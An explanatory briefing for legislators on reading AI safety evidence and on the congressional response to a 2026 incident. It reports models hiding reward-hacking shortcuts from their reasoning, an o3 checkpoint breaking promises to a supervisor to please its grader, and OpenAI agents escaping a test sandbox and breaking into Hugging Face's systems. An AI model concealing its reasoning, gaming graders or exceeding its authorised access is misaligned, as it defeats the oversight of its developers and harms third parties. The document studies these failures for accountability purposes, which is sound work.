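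If we assume that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the features, we can work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 shortcuts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this assumption, the number of shortcuts the model left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. The number it mentioned fell by only about 10 per cent. The fall could be this small because a model can mention a shortcut in a few words instead of several sentences.

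If the 61 per cent fall, from 888 to 346, had been in mentioned shortcuts rather than words, and 36.4 per cent of all shortcuts were silent by the end, the total would have dropped to about 544. The model would have been cheating roughly half as often. A member who thought Google had counted shortcuts could therefore get the direction of the change wrong, even if they knew the silent share. It would be better to ask how many shortcuts the model took at the start and at the end, and how many it mentioned each time.

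In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer reached the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, and Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A committee investigating the Axios sources' description of models that hid their reasoning can therefore ask each company whether any of its training penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning.

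But the run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the 36.4 per cent is not the rate at which Gemini 4 Argon, or any other model Google sells, conceals its shortcuts. A member who wanted that rate would have to ask for it.

### One success rate for many kinds of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

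The results varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. People who are alarmed about AI and people who are reassured can each cite one of these figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, accurately reported both the high success rate and that agents "fail 75%" of the complex coding tasks.

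An average over such different tasks can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and the success rates stayed at 79 and 25 per cent. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 36 per cent:

0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25 = 35.8

If researchers noticed that the agents were good at monitoring and made monitoring four-fifths of the tasks, the overall rate would be 68 per cent, even though the agents would be no more capable than before.

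OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the doubling in its figures since March could come from better agents, better judgment about which tasks to assign them, or both. To separate the two, a committee could ask OpenAI to give its March and October agents the same fixed set of tasks.

A committee should also ask what counts as a success. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Counting those tasks as successes would more than double the success rate, compared with counting only tasks the agents finished alone. A witness who quotes a success rate without saying whether help was allowed could be using either definition.

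The time bands are also easy to misread. "Two to four hours" is an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent took, and it doesn't measure how often a person would succeed at the same task. People often fail at research tasks, and 46 per cent would look much more impressive next to a human success rate of 60 per cent than next to one of 98 per cent.

None of the figures directly measures how much faster AI research is going. If agents take over the easiest half of the tasks and people remain busy with the hardest, the work may speed up only a little.

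### A promise to a supervisor

In reinforcement learning, developers often use an automated grader to decide which answers to reward. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, it is impossible to tell which the model has learned by watching it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader.

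Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took two copies of the same model. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second should be more honest if it follows the grader.

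The researchers had to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's because, in their early experiments, a model told only what one authority preferred tended to infer that the others agreed. A model that learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code might then adopt that style to satisfy its users rather than the grader.

The test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then gave it a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, with about 300 runs for each figure:

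| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The finding is the gap, which means that the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it saw any of the invented documents, so the 87 per cent on its own does not show that the documents taught it to break them. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour.

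Højmark and colleagues had other evidence that the gap was real, including a similar gap in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. They also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, across 14 coding evaluations. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. But the increase was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations.

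A committee can't learn from this experiment how often ChatGPT breaks its promises. The checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, and the researchers had given them false beliefs and put them in a situation that forced a choice. Højmark and colleagues say their claims hold only for the narrow range of tasks they tested.

The paper does give reasons to worry about finished models. A model that aims to please its grader would also try to please a grader that checks for safety, so it could do well in safety training without changing its aim. That argument is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. The paper also cites METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. For a committee interested in deployed models, that finding is more direct evidence than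 the 87 per cent figure.

The experiments also don't show that this kind of training always has the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after the relevant training, but the effect didn't appear. One failure on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but a senator who said that "reinforcement learning teaches AI to lie" would be claiming much more than the evidence supports.

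### From the test to ordinary use

When researchers build a test to provoke a behaviour, its rate in ordinary use depends on two things:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

Suppose one task in 100,000 puts a model in a position like the one with the supervisor, and the model breaks its promise 87 per cent of the time. It would then break about nine promises in every million tasks. If one task in 100 is like that, it would break 8,700. The experiment measures only how often the model breaks its promise in that position, so the frequency of such tasks has to come from records of real use.

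Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and chose the user's preferred code style. They had trained the beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt, partly to avoid this problem. A committee could ask any evaluator how often the model appeared to notice it was being tested, and whether it behaved better when it did.

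Studying real conversations avoids some of these difficulties. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a study of how Google's models acquire their safety behaviour, used both specially built tests and 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. Other AI models, called autoraters, then checked the responses for bad behaviour. The researchers warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false positives.

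When a behaviour is rare, false flags often outnumber real cases. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 10,000, a sample of 50,000 contains about five real cases. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless response out of 500, it adds about 100 false ones. A company could then truthfully report about 105 flagged responses, even though only about five were real. Members should ask how many of the flagged cases a person checked, and how many of those were real.

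### When a test finds nothing

Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior. How reassuring this is depends largely on how many times Google ran the tests.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

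(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a test produces no failures in n independent runs, the result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures that would mean in a million uses |
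|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a witness says "we ran it 300 times and it never happened," the model might still fail 10,000 times in a million uses, or it might never fail. The witness can't tell which from those 300 runs alone.

The runs also have to be independent. If an evaluator runs 30 different prompts ten times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the prompt, the 300 runs provide no more information than running each prompt once. The limit is then 10 per cent. A member should ask how many different situations the runs covered, as well as how many runs there were. Even a huge number of runs supports a conclusion only about situations like those in the test.

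Ordinary testing is impractical for very rare failures. Ruling out a model that resists shutdown once in ten million tasks would take about 30 million runs without a failure. This is the best argument for tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour, since a few hundred runs may be enough to find it when the circumstances make it likely. The objection "You built the test to make it fail" is therefore fair when the test is used to estimate how often a failure happens, but weak when it is used to show that the failure can happen at all.

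### Who ran the test and who can edit the report

The first two results came from Google and OpenAI, which were studying their own systems. Højmark and colleagues' paper was a joint project that outsiders couldn't have done alone, because it required unreleased checkpoints of o3. The people with the best access to a model often work for the company that made it or depend on its cooperation, while an independent researcher may have to use a different model, as vigji did.

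In autumn 2026, two companies tried to give outsiders better access. Anthropic (2026) announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*, and compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI (2026) described agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, including Transluce and Goodfire, which both study how AI models work and behave.

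| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

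Anthropic's terms appear to give METR broader access, while OpenAI's arrangement covers more organisations, which could find different problems by using different methods. An agreed scope may work well if it includes the most dangerous systems, but a favourable report provides no information about a company's strongest internal model if the scope leaves that model out.

The redaction terms are harder to compare. "Confidential information" could cover almost any result about an unreleased model. "Narrow" sounds stricter, but its meaning depends on who decides what is narrow. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the report comes out after the model's release, or after a committee has voted.

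Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. A witness who says that "independent experts tested the model" could mean evaluators with an employee's access or a group that could see much less, and members should ask which.

A committee can learn a lot about these arrangements without seeing anything confidential. It could ask each evaluator which requests for access the company refused, how many passages the company removed from the report, whether any of those passages contained a failure rate, and how many days the company delayed publication. METR works with both companies, so it could answer these questions about each.

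## The questions put to OpenAI after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, its models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Members of Congress from both parties soon wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Their letters all concerned the same incident, which allows an unusually direct comparison between general demands and specific questions.

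People outside Congress had already worked out much of what to ask OpenAI. By 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had posted 13 points for OpenAI to explain. The security company Penligent had listed eight things that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, starting with which models had taken part. Even without a computer scientist on staff, a congressional office could have used most of Penligent's list in a letter to OpenAI.

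### A briefing, a pause and the logs

Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote a joint letter on 31 July, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published. They mentioned "a number of serious questions" about how OpenAI secures and monitors its tests, but requested a briefing instead of listing them. A private briefing could work well because staff can follow up a vague reply on the spot, but nobody outside the room can tell what Ogles and Ramirez wanted to know or whether they found out.

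On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to "Pause AI development". He asked no questions, requested no records and set no date. The best part of his letter quotes the companies' own promises. OpenAI, for example, had said in 2025 that if AI capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, the company would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders declared that AI capabilities had reached that threshold. He could have asked which models each company had assessed against its threshold, and with what result.

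It is hard to say from Sanders's letter whether OpenAI did what he wanted. Three days before the letter, OpenAI had announced a pause in internal work on a new model called Astra while it tightened security, according to Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*. It released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI could say that it had paused before Sanders asked, while Sanders could say that it had never paused AI development at all.

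Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, raised the same subject on the same day with questions that OpenAI could answer. Altman had said in an interview that the company "paused training" after it detected the incident. Casar asked whether OpenAI had "paused training on all models or just the prototype" and, if training had resumed, why the company thought it was safe.

That was one of 23 numbered questions, with 33 lettered parts, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). Ramirez was again among the signatories, who numbered 29 members of Congress. They asked OpenAI to release its logs publicly and to answer by 24 August. They also asked for a dated timeline, the name and version of each model, and the number of times such models had reached the internet without authorisation.

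By September, senators had more to ask about because OpenAI and outside investigators had published reports. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities". He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what the investigators could see. Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

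Hawley's letter had the same date as Blumenthal's. He asked 16 questions and demanded documents, including internal communications. He described the inquiry as covering the hacking and "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). If Hawley ever has to show a court that a question is pertinent, that will be much easier for a question about the hacking than for one about the allegations.

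| Letter | System named | Record or action sought | Deadline | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July | The OpenAI models in the incident | A briefing | None | Chair and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee |
| Sanders, 10 August | None | A pause by three companies | None | Senator in the minority |
| Casar and 28 others, 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model | Logs, a timeline and answers to 23 questions | 24 August | House members in the minority |
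| Blumenthal, 9 September | OpenAI's agents, and GPT-6 Astra | Lists of incidents and websites, and answers about the audit | 24 September | Senator in the minority |
| Hawley, 9 September | The OpenAI agents in the incident | Documents and answers to 16 questions | 1 October | Chair of a Senate subcommittee |

None of these letters legally required a reply.

### Four questions and the clairvoyant

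Howard's clairvoyant, who knows every fact but won't guess what anybody means, can help to show which of the lawmakers' questions were clear.

| Question | Who asked it | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "When did the agent achieve internet access?" | Casar | Almost |
| "When did OpenAI first become aware that its models were able to circumvent sandboxes?" | Casar | No |
| "When was the Committee informed about these breaches" | Blumenthal | Yes, with one date for each breach |
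| "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" | Hawley | No |

The question about internet access describes an observable event, and a log should show when it happened. But when Casar wrote it, the public knew of only one agent, which had spent about four days on the internet in July. Investigators later found that roughly 1,200 agents had been coordinating, and that agents had first reached the internet on 26 May. The clairvoyant would therefore have to ask which agent he meant, and a company that wanted to mislead him could have answered about one from July. Asking "When did any agent first reach the internet?" would have prevented this.

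Casar's question about sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for testing software, is less precise than it looks because employees of a company can become aware of the same problem at different times. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* summarises OpenAI's account. One of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the company says it didn't understand the implications at the time. On 19 July its security staff saw something unusual, and a day later they linked it to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore defend answering either May or July. Casar could have asked when an employee first recorded such an event, and when somebody told Altman.

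Blumenthal's question avoids this problem because it names the recipient, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the company's board. The committee's minutes or emails should contain the date.

Hawley's question about liability doesn't name a system or an event, and Altman is the wrong person to answer it, since courts decide who is liable. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a partial answer when he told CNBC that the incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", as Yildirim reported in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But Hugging Face couldn't tell from this whether it would win a lawsuit. Hawley wants a law on liability, so his question is one for Congress. The Next Web suggests better questions for Altman, such as why the evaluations restarted on 8 July and who authorised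 that.

### The reply of 31 August

OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week after his deadline. It referred him mostly to published material, including its own report of 26 August and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) wrote back two days later that the response was "insufficient" and that OpenAI hadn't released the logs.

Although the information OpenAI had provided was incomplete, he concluded in the same letter that it revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and each time the company had let its evaluations continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, likewise found that OpenAI admitted in its report that it had missed warnings.

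The answers that Casar had, and the ones he said were missing, form a pattern:

| What Casar asked | What OpenAI or the published reports provided |
|---|---|
| When did the models reach the internet? | 26 May |
| When did they get into Hugging Face? | They found and used its credentials between 10 and 12 July |
| When did OpenAI find out? | It noticed unusual activity on 19 July and made the connection the next day |
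| What were the models told to do, and how were they scored? | A description, without the actual prompt |
| How many times had models reached the internet without authorisation? | No count, though a footnote mentions earlier activities in May and June |
| How many times in the past year had a model used inside the company exceeded its authority? | No answer |
| What risk level had OpenAI assigned to the models, when, and who decided? | No answer |

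OpenAI gave dates for the well-known incident but didn't say how often similar incidents had happened. That frequency matters more to a legislator deciding whether the incident was isolated or a sign of a wider problem.

One possible reason is that OpenAI didn't know. On 25 September, nearly four weeks after the reply, Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) cited two people briefed on the matter who said the company was still trying to find out everything its agents had done. Blumenthal also pointed to outside researchers who had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

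If OpenAI didn't know, it could have told Casar so. He asked in his letter, "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?" He also asked whether the company believed it had identified every unauthorised action. Answering "No, and here is what we haven't checked" would have been embarrassing, but a committee could have used that answer to decide which logs to examine next.

Sanders's argument depends on the unanswered question about risk levels. He had told the companies to keep their promises because AI had reached a critical threshold. If OpenAI had classified a model as "critical", it would have had to explain why it was still developing that model. If it had chosen a lower level, Sanders could have challenged the assessment.

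Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer, and Rep. Casar sent it a similar letter. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, he complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered most of his questions. He thought its most notable omission was the number of times in the past year that a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. OpenAI had left out the same count, so its attitude to Congress can't be the whole explanation. Both companies may have lacked the record, or both may have thought the number would look bad.

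Casar's verdict is not neutral. OpenAI maintained that it had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, and Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that nothing required the company to publish so much detail. One of Casar's complaints is also unfair. He had asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" no repeat of the incident, and objected that it said nothing about this. An honest engineer couldn't have given that guarantee, because no number of clean test runs can rule out every future failure, and a promise from Altman would have provided very little assurance.

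Three more deadlines followed. Casar asked for full responses by 15 September, Blumenthal's deadline was 24 September and Hawley's was 1 October. By early December none of the three lawmakers appeared to have published a reply from OpenAI, although the company may have answered privately. Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents the day before his deadline, and Altman declined to attend.

### Why precision wasn't enough

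Casar could not compel an answer. He and his co-signers belong to the minority party in the House, and they evidently knew that a letter might not be enough, because on the same day they asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In that second letter, also published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), they urged him to work with the relevant committees. Gizmodo notes that Johnson couldn't issue a subpoena on his own either.

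Hawley was better placed to get answers because he was a subcommittee chair in the majority. But as The Next Web wrote, "Sixteen questions and a deadline are not a subpoena", and companies often respond to congressional letters with documents that answer none of the questions. A chair's letter is stronger mainly because the company has to consider what the committee might do next.

Companies can also leave things out of their answers. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, noticed that the report contained essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, while METR's report contained a good deal. For a committee that wants to know whether the agents understood they were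 breaking rules, the models' own words are much better evidence than a summary by the company that trained them.

Some redactions are reasonable, because the logs of a break-in could contain passwords, other companies' data and methods that somebody else could copy. Casar asked OpenAI to release the logs publicly, which gave the company a good reason to refuse. He could have asked it to show the full logs to cleared committee staff and publish only the counts and dates. The people writing the law might have learned more that way, although the public would have learned less. Hawley had tried a similar approach in 2025, when he demanded documents about chatbots from several technology companies. According to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, companies with proprietary material could negotiate a confidentiality agreement with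 his staff.

The outside investigation couldn't fill the gaps, because it was also incomplete. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access, couldn't see all of the models' output, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The first entry on the message board that the agents used to coordinate dates from 12 May, 45 days before that period began, and OpenAI's security team didn't notice anything unusual until six days after it ended.

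This matters because OpenAI had cited the investigation in its reply. Casar wanted to know how often models had got out, and the investigators hadn't seen enough of the record to tell him. METR listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. A committee that receives an outside report as an answer should check that the report covers the same period as the question.

Blumenthal and Casar also gave different accounts of the investigation's limits. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had provided data on only one week, whereas Casar's dates span 18 days. Somebody may have confused the days of data with the days of access. METR or Redwood could settle the matter and are worth asking, since senators may repeat the wrong figure for years.

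### Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission

On 3 August, while members of Congress were asking OpenAI for answers, the attorneys general of 15 states sent the company a letter telling it to preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Each category begins with the words "All materials relating in any way to". No witness could answer a question that broad, but the wording makes sense in an instruction to keep records, because the attorneys general didn't yet know which records would matter. They also warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for losing evidence if they later sued.

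The attorneys general also wanted a pause, but a much narrower one than Sanders wanted. They told OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it was able to run them "in a controlled and responsible way". The condition for restarting is vague, but the demand covers a specific activity, so an inspector could check whether OpenAI had stopped, and the company could comply without halting the rest of its research.

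The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further and investigated OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that federal agencies use to gather evidence before they decide whether to sue. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

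Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's report. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make senior executives testify. By the end of October it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

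OpenAI had let Casar's first deadline pass. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the press it would "engage constructively with the FTC". OpenAI had also been polite about the congressional letters, and its statement didn't guarantee a complete answer. Unlike the letters' senders, though, the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands.

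The FTC also has a different purpose, which is to investigate possible violations of consumer protection law. It is interested in marketing because it can compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's own incident records. But an internal test could be very dangerous even if the company deceived no customers. The FTC might then close the case, and Congress would still not know how often models had escaped. The agency also generally keeps the documents it subpoenas confidential while it investigates, so legislators can't rely on them to answer their own questions.

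### An earlier set of questions

Two years before the incident, five senators sent OpenAI a letter that was also fairly specific, prompted by press reports about the company's safety and employment practices. Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King asked 12 questions on 22 July 2024 and requested answers by 13 August, according to the text published by Sen. Schatz's office (2024).

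The first question was about OpenAI's public commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research. This was an excellent subject because the commitment included a number. The senators asked whether the company planned to honour the commitment. If it did, they asked it to describe the steps it was taking. It had to state the percentage only if it did not. OpenAI could therefore answer "yes" and leave out the figure that would have shown whether it was keeping its promise. The senators could have asked for the percentage in either case.

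Other questions were easy to satisfy. The senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and a company could truthfully say yes if it had given one expert access for an afternoon. In 2026 Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood had unrestricted access to particular logs "for the whole duration of the rogue operation". He could be that specific because there was now an audit to ask about, and there were reports of what it had left out.

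In their 2024 letter, the senators asked how large a pattern of misuse or a safety risk had to become before OpenAI's monitoring would be highly likely to catch it. That question looks better in hindsight, because in 2026 more than two months passed between the agents' first message and the day OpenAI's security team linked its agents to the break-in. But the senators were asking about released models, and none of their 12 questions was about how OpenAI monitored its models during internal tests, where the incident began.

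### What one incident can show

The letters of 2026 don't show whether specific questions work better than general demands, or whether they work at all, because the letters differed in too many other ways. Sanders wanted the companies to act, while Casar wanted information. Hawley, unlike Casar, chaired a subcommittee. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote after OpenAI had published its report, so they could ask about details that nobody in Congress knew of in August.

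The letters may also have had little to do with the answers that did appear. OpenAI was under pressure from journalists, researchers, customers and 15 attorneys general, and it might have published the same timeline if Casar had never written. Because OpenAI received both letters, there is no way to observe what it would have published after receiving only Sanders's.

There is better evidence for a smaller point, that specific questions make it easier to show what a company hasn't answered. Two days after OpenAI's reply, Casar listed nine matters it had left unanswered, most of which matched a numbered question. Anyone can compare his two letters and judge whether his complaints are fair, including the unreasonable one about a guarantee. Sanders couldn't make such a list because he hadn't asked the companies for anything they could be shown to have withheld.

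Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary, and neither answered. That makes it the best question for a committee to repeat, word for word, with a subpoena to both companies. If they produced the number, the obstacle in August was probably a lack of legal force. If they swore that they had never kept count, a stronger letter wouldn't have helped, and Congress would have to consider whether to make them start.

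## What a law needs: definitions, thresholds and room for judgment

If Congress required AI companies to count how often their models act outside their authorised boundaries, it would have to define a boundary, set a date for the count and give somebody the power to check it. The argument that vague framings make regulation unworkable is about laws that omit these details, and it rests on three premises.

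A legal duty must be specific enough for a company to know what to do. Suppose a statute ordered developers to keep AI under control. One company might hire people to watch its agents, another might install a stop command, and a third might change nothing because it believed it already complied. None of them could tell from the statute whether it was right. If the statute instead required developers to be able to halt every copy of a model within ten minutes, their engineers would know what to build.

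A regulator must also be able to detect a breach. An inspector can test the ten-minute duty by ordering a drill and timing it. But two inspectors deciding whether a company kept its AI "under control" could see the same things and reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken.

Finally, a court must be able to review the regulator's decisions, partly by comparing them with the statute. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court recognised that a few statutes are so broad that a court has "no law to apply". Under such a statute, a regulator could punish one company and spare its rival for the same conduct, and a judge would have little basis to object.

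These premises are sound, and a law that merely prohibited AI from being out of control would fail on every count. But a vague speech can still lead to a precise law. Sanders's call to "pause advanced AI development NOW" contained no threshold, but the pause in his bill has one. The argument also assumes that nobody fills in the details after a law passes, when doing so is a large part of agencies' work.

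### Fair warning

American courts can strike down a law because it is too vague. The Supreme Court explained why in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had taken part in a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, and the city prosecuted him under an ordinance against wilfully making any noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session.

The Court's reasons resemble the premises above. People can't obey a law if they can't tell what it forbids, and police officers, judges and juries may apply it arbitrarily without a clear standard. A vague law that touches on speech can also deter people from legal speech. Yet the Court upheld the noise ordinance. It accepted that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language" but thought the setting made the words clear enough, since a court could consider whether a noise disrupted the normal work of a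 particular school.

How much vagueness a court will accept depends on the penalty. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned a village's licensing rules for shops that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws because the consequences of unclear wording are less severe. It is also more lenient with business regulation, since a company can study the law in advance and ask the regulator what it means. But in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court applied the strict test to deportation because, though civil, it is a drastic penalty.

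The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, would probably get the strict test because it threatens individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with dissolution. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so a prosecutor has to prove something about the defendant's state of mind. That requirement normally makes a vague law fairer, but it might not help much here. A researcher who has followed the debate over whether the ban already covers today's models knows there is a risk that it does, and could look reckless for doing their ordinary work.

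In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a phrase about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury", largely because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. The Court did not object in general to juries assessing the risk of what a defendant actually did. A similar difficulty could arise under the superintelligence bill, which forbids any system with a "precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. If a jury had only those words to apply, it would have to estimate the path to a technology that may not exist yet. The bill also lists six such characteristics, which makes the task easier if the items are clear.

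### Four texts and the July break-in

Legislators have chosen very different definitions and thresholds. The table compares two laws in force with two bills in Congress. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first. In the table, an operation is a single arithmetic step in training a model.

| Text | What triggers the duty | What it requires | Who checks |
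|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | A "serious incident" involving a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
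| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 | Developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Taking part in federal tests before deployment | The Department of Energy |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 | Superintelligence or a precursor characteristic; for the pause, 10²⁵ operations or more | No development or possession of banned systems; a pause on the rest, then a charter | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

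The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a test of the two laws. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from a loss of control. The statute doesn't define loss of control, but requiring death or injury keeps the category small. Nobody appears to have been hurt in July, so only the fourth kind could apply.

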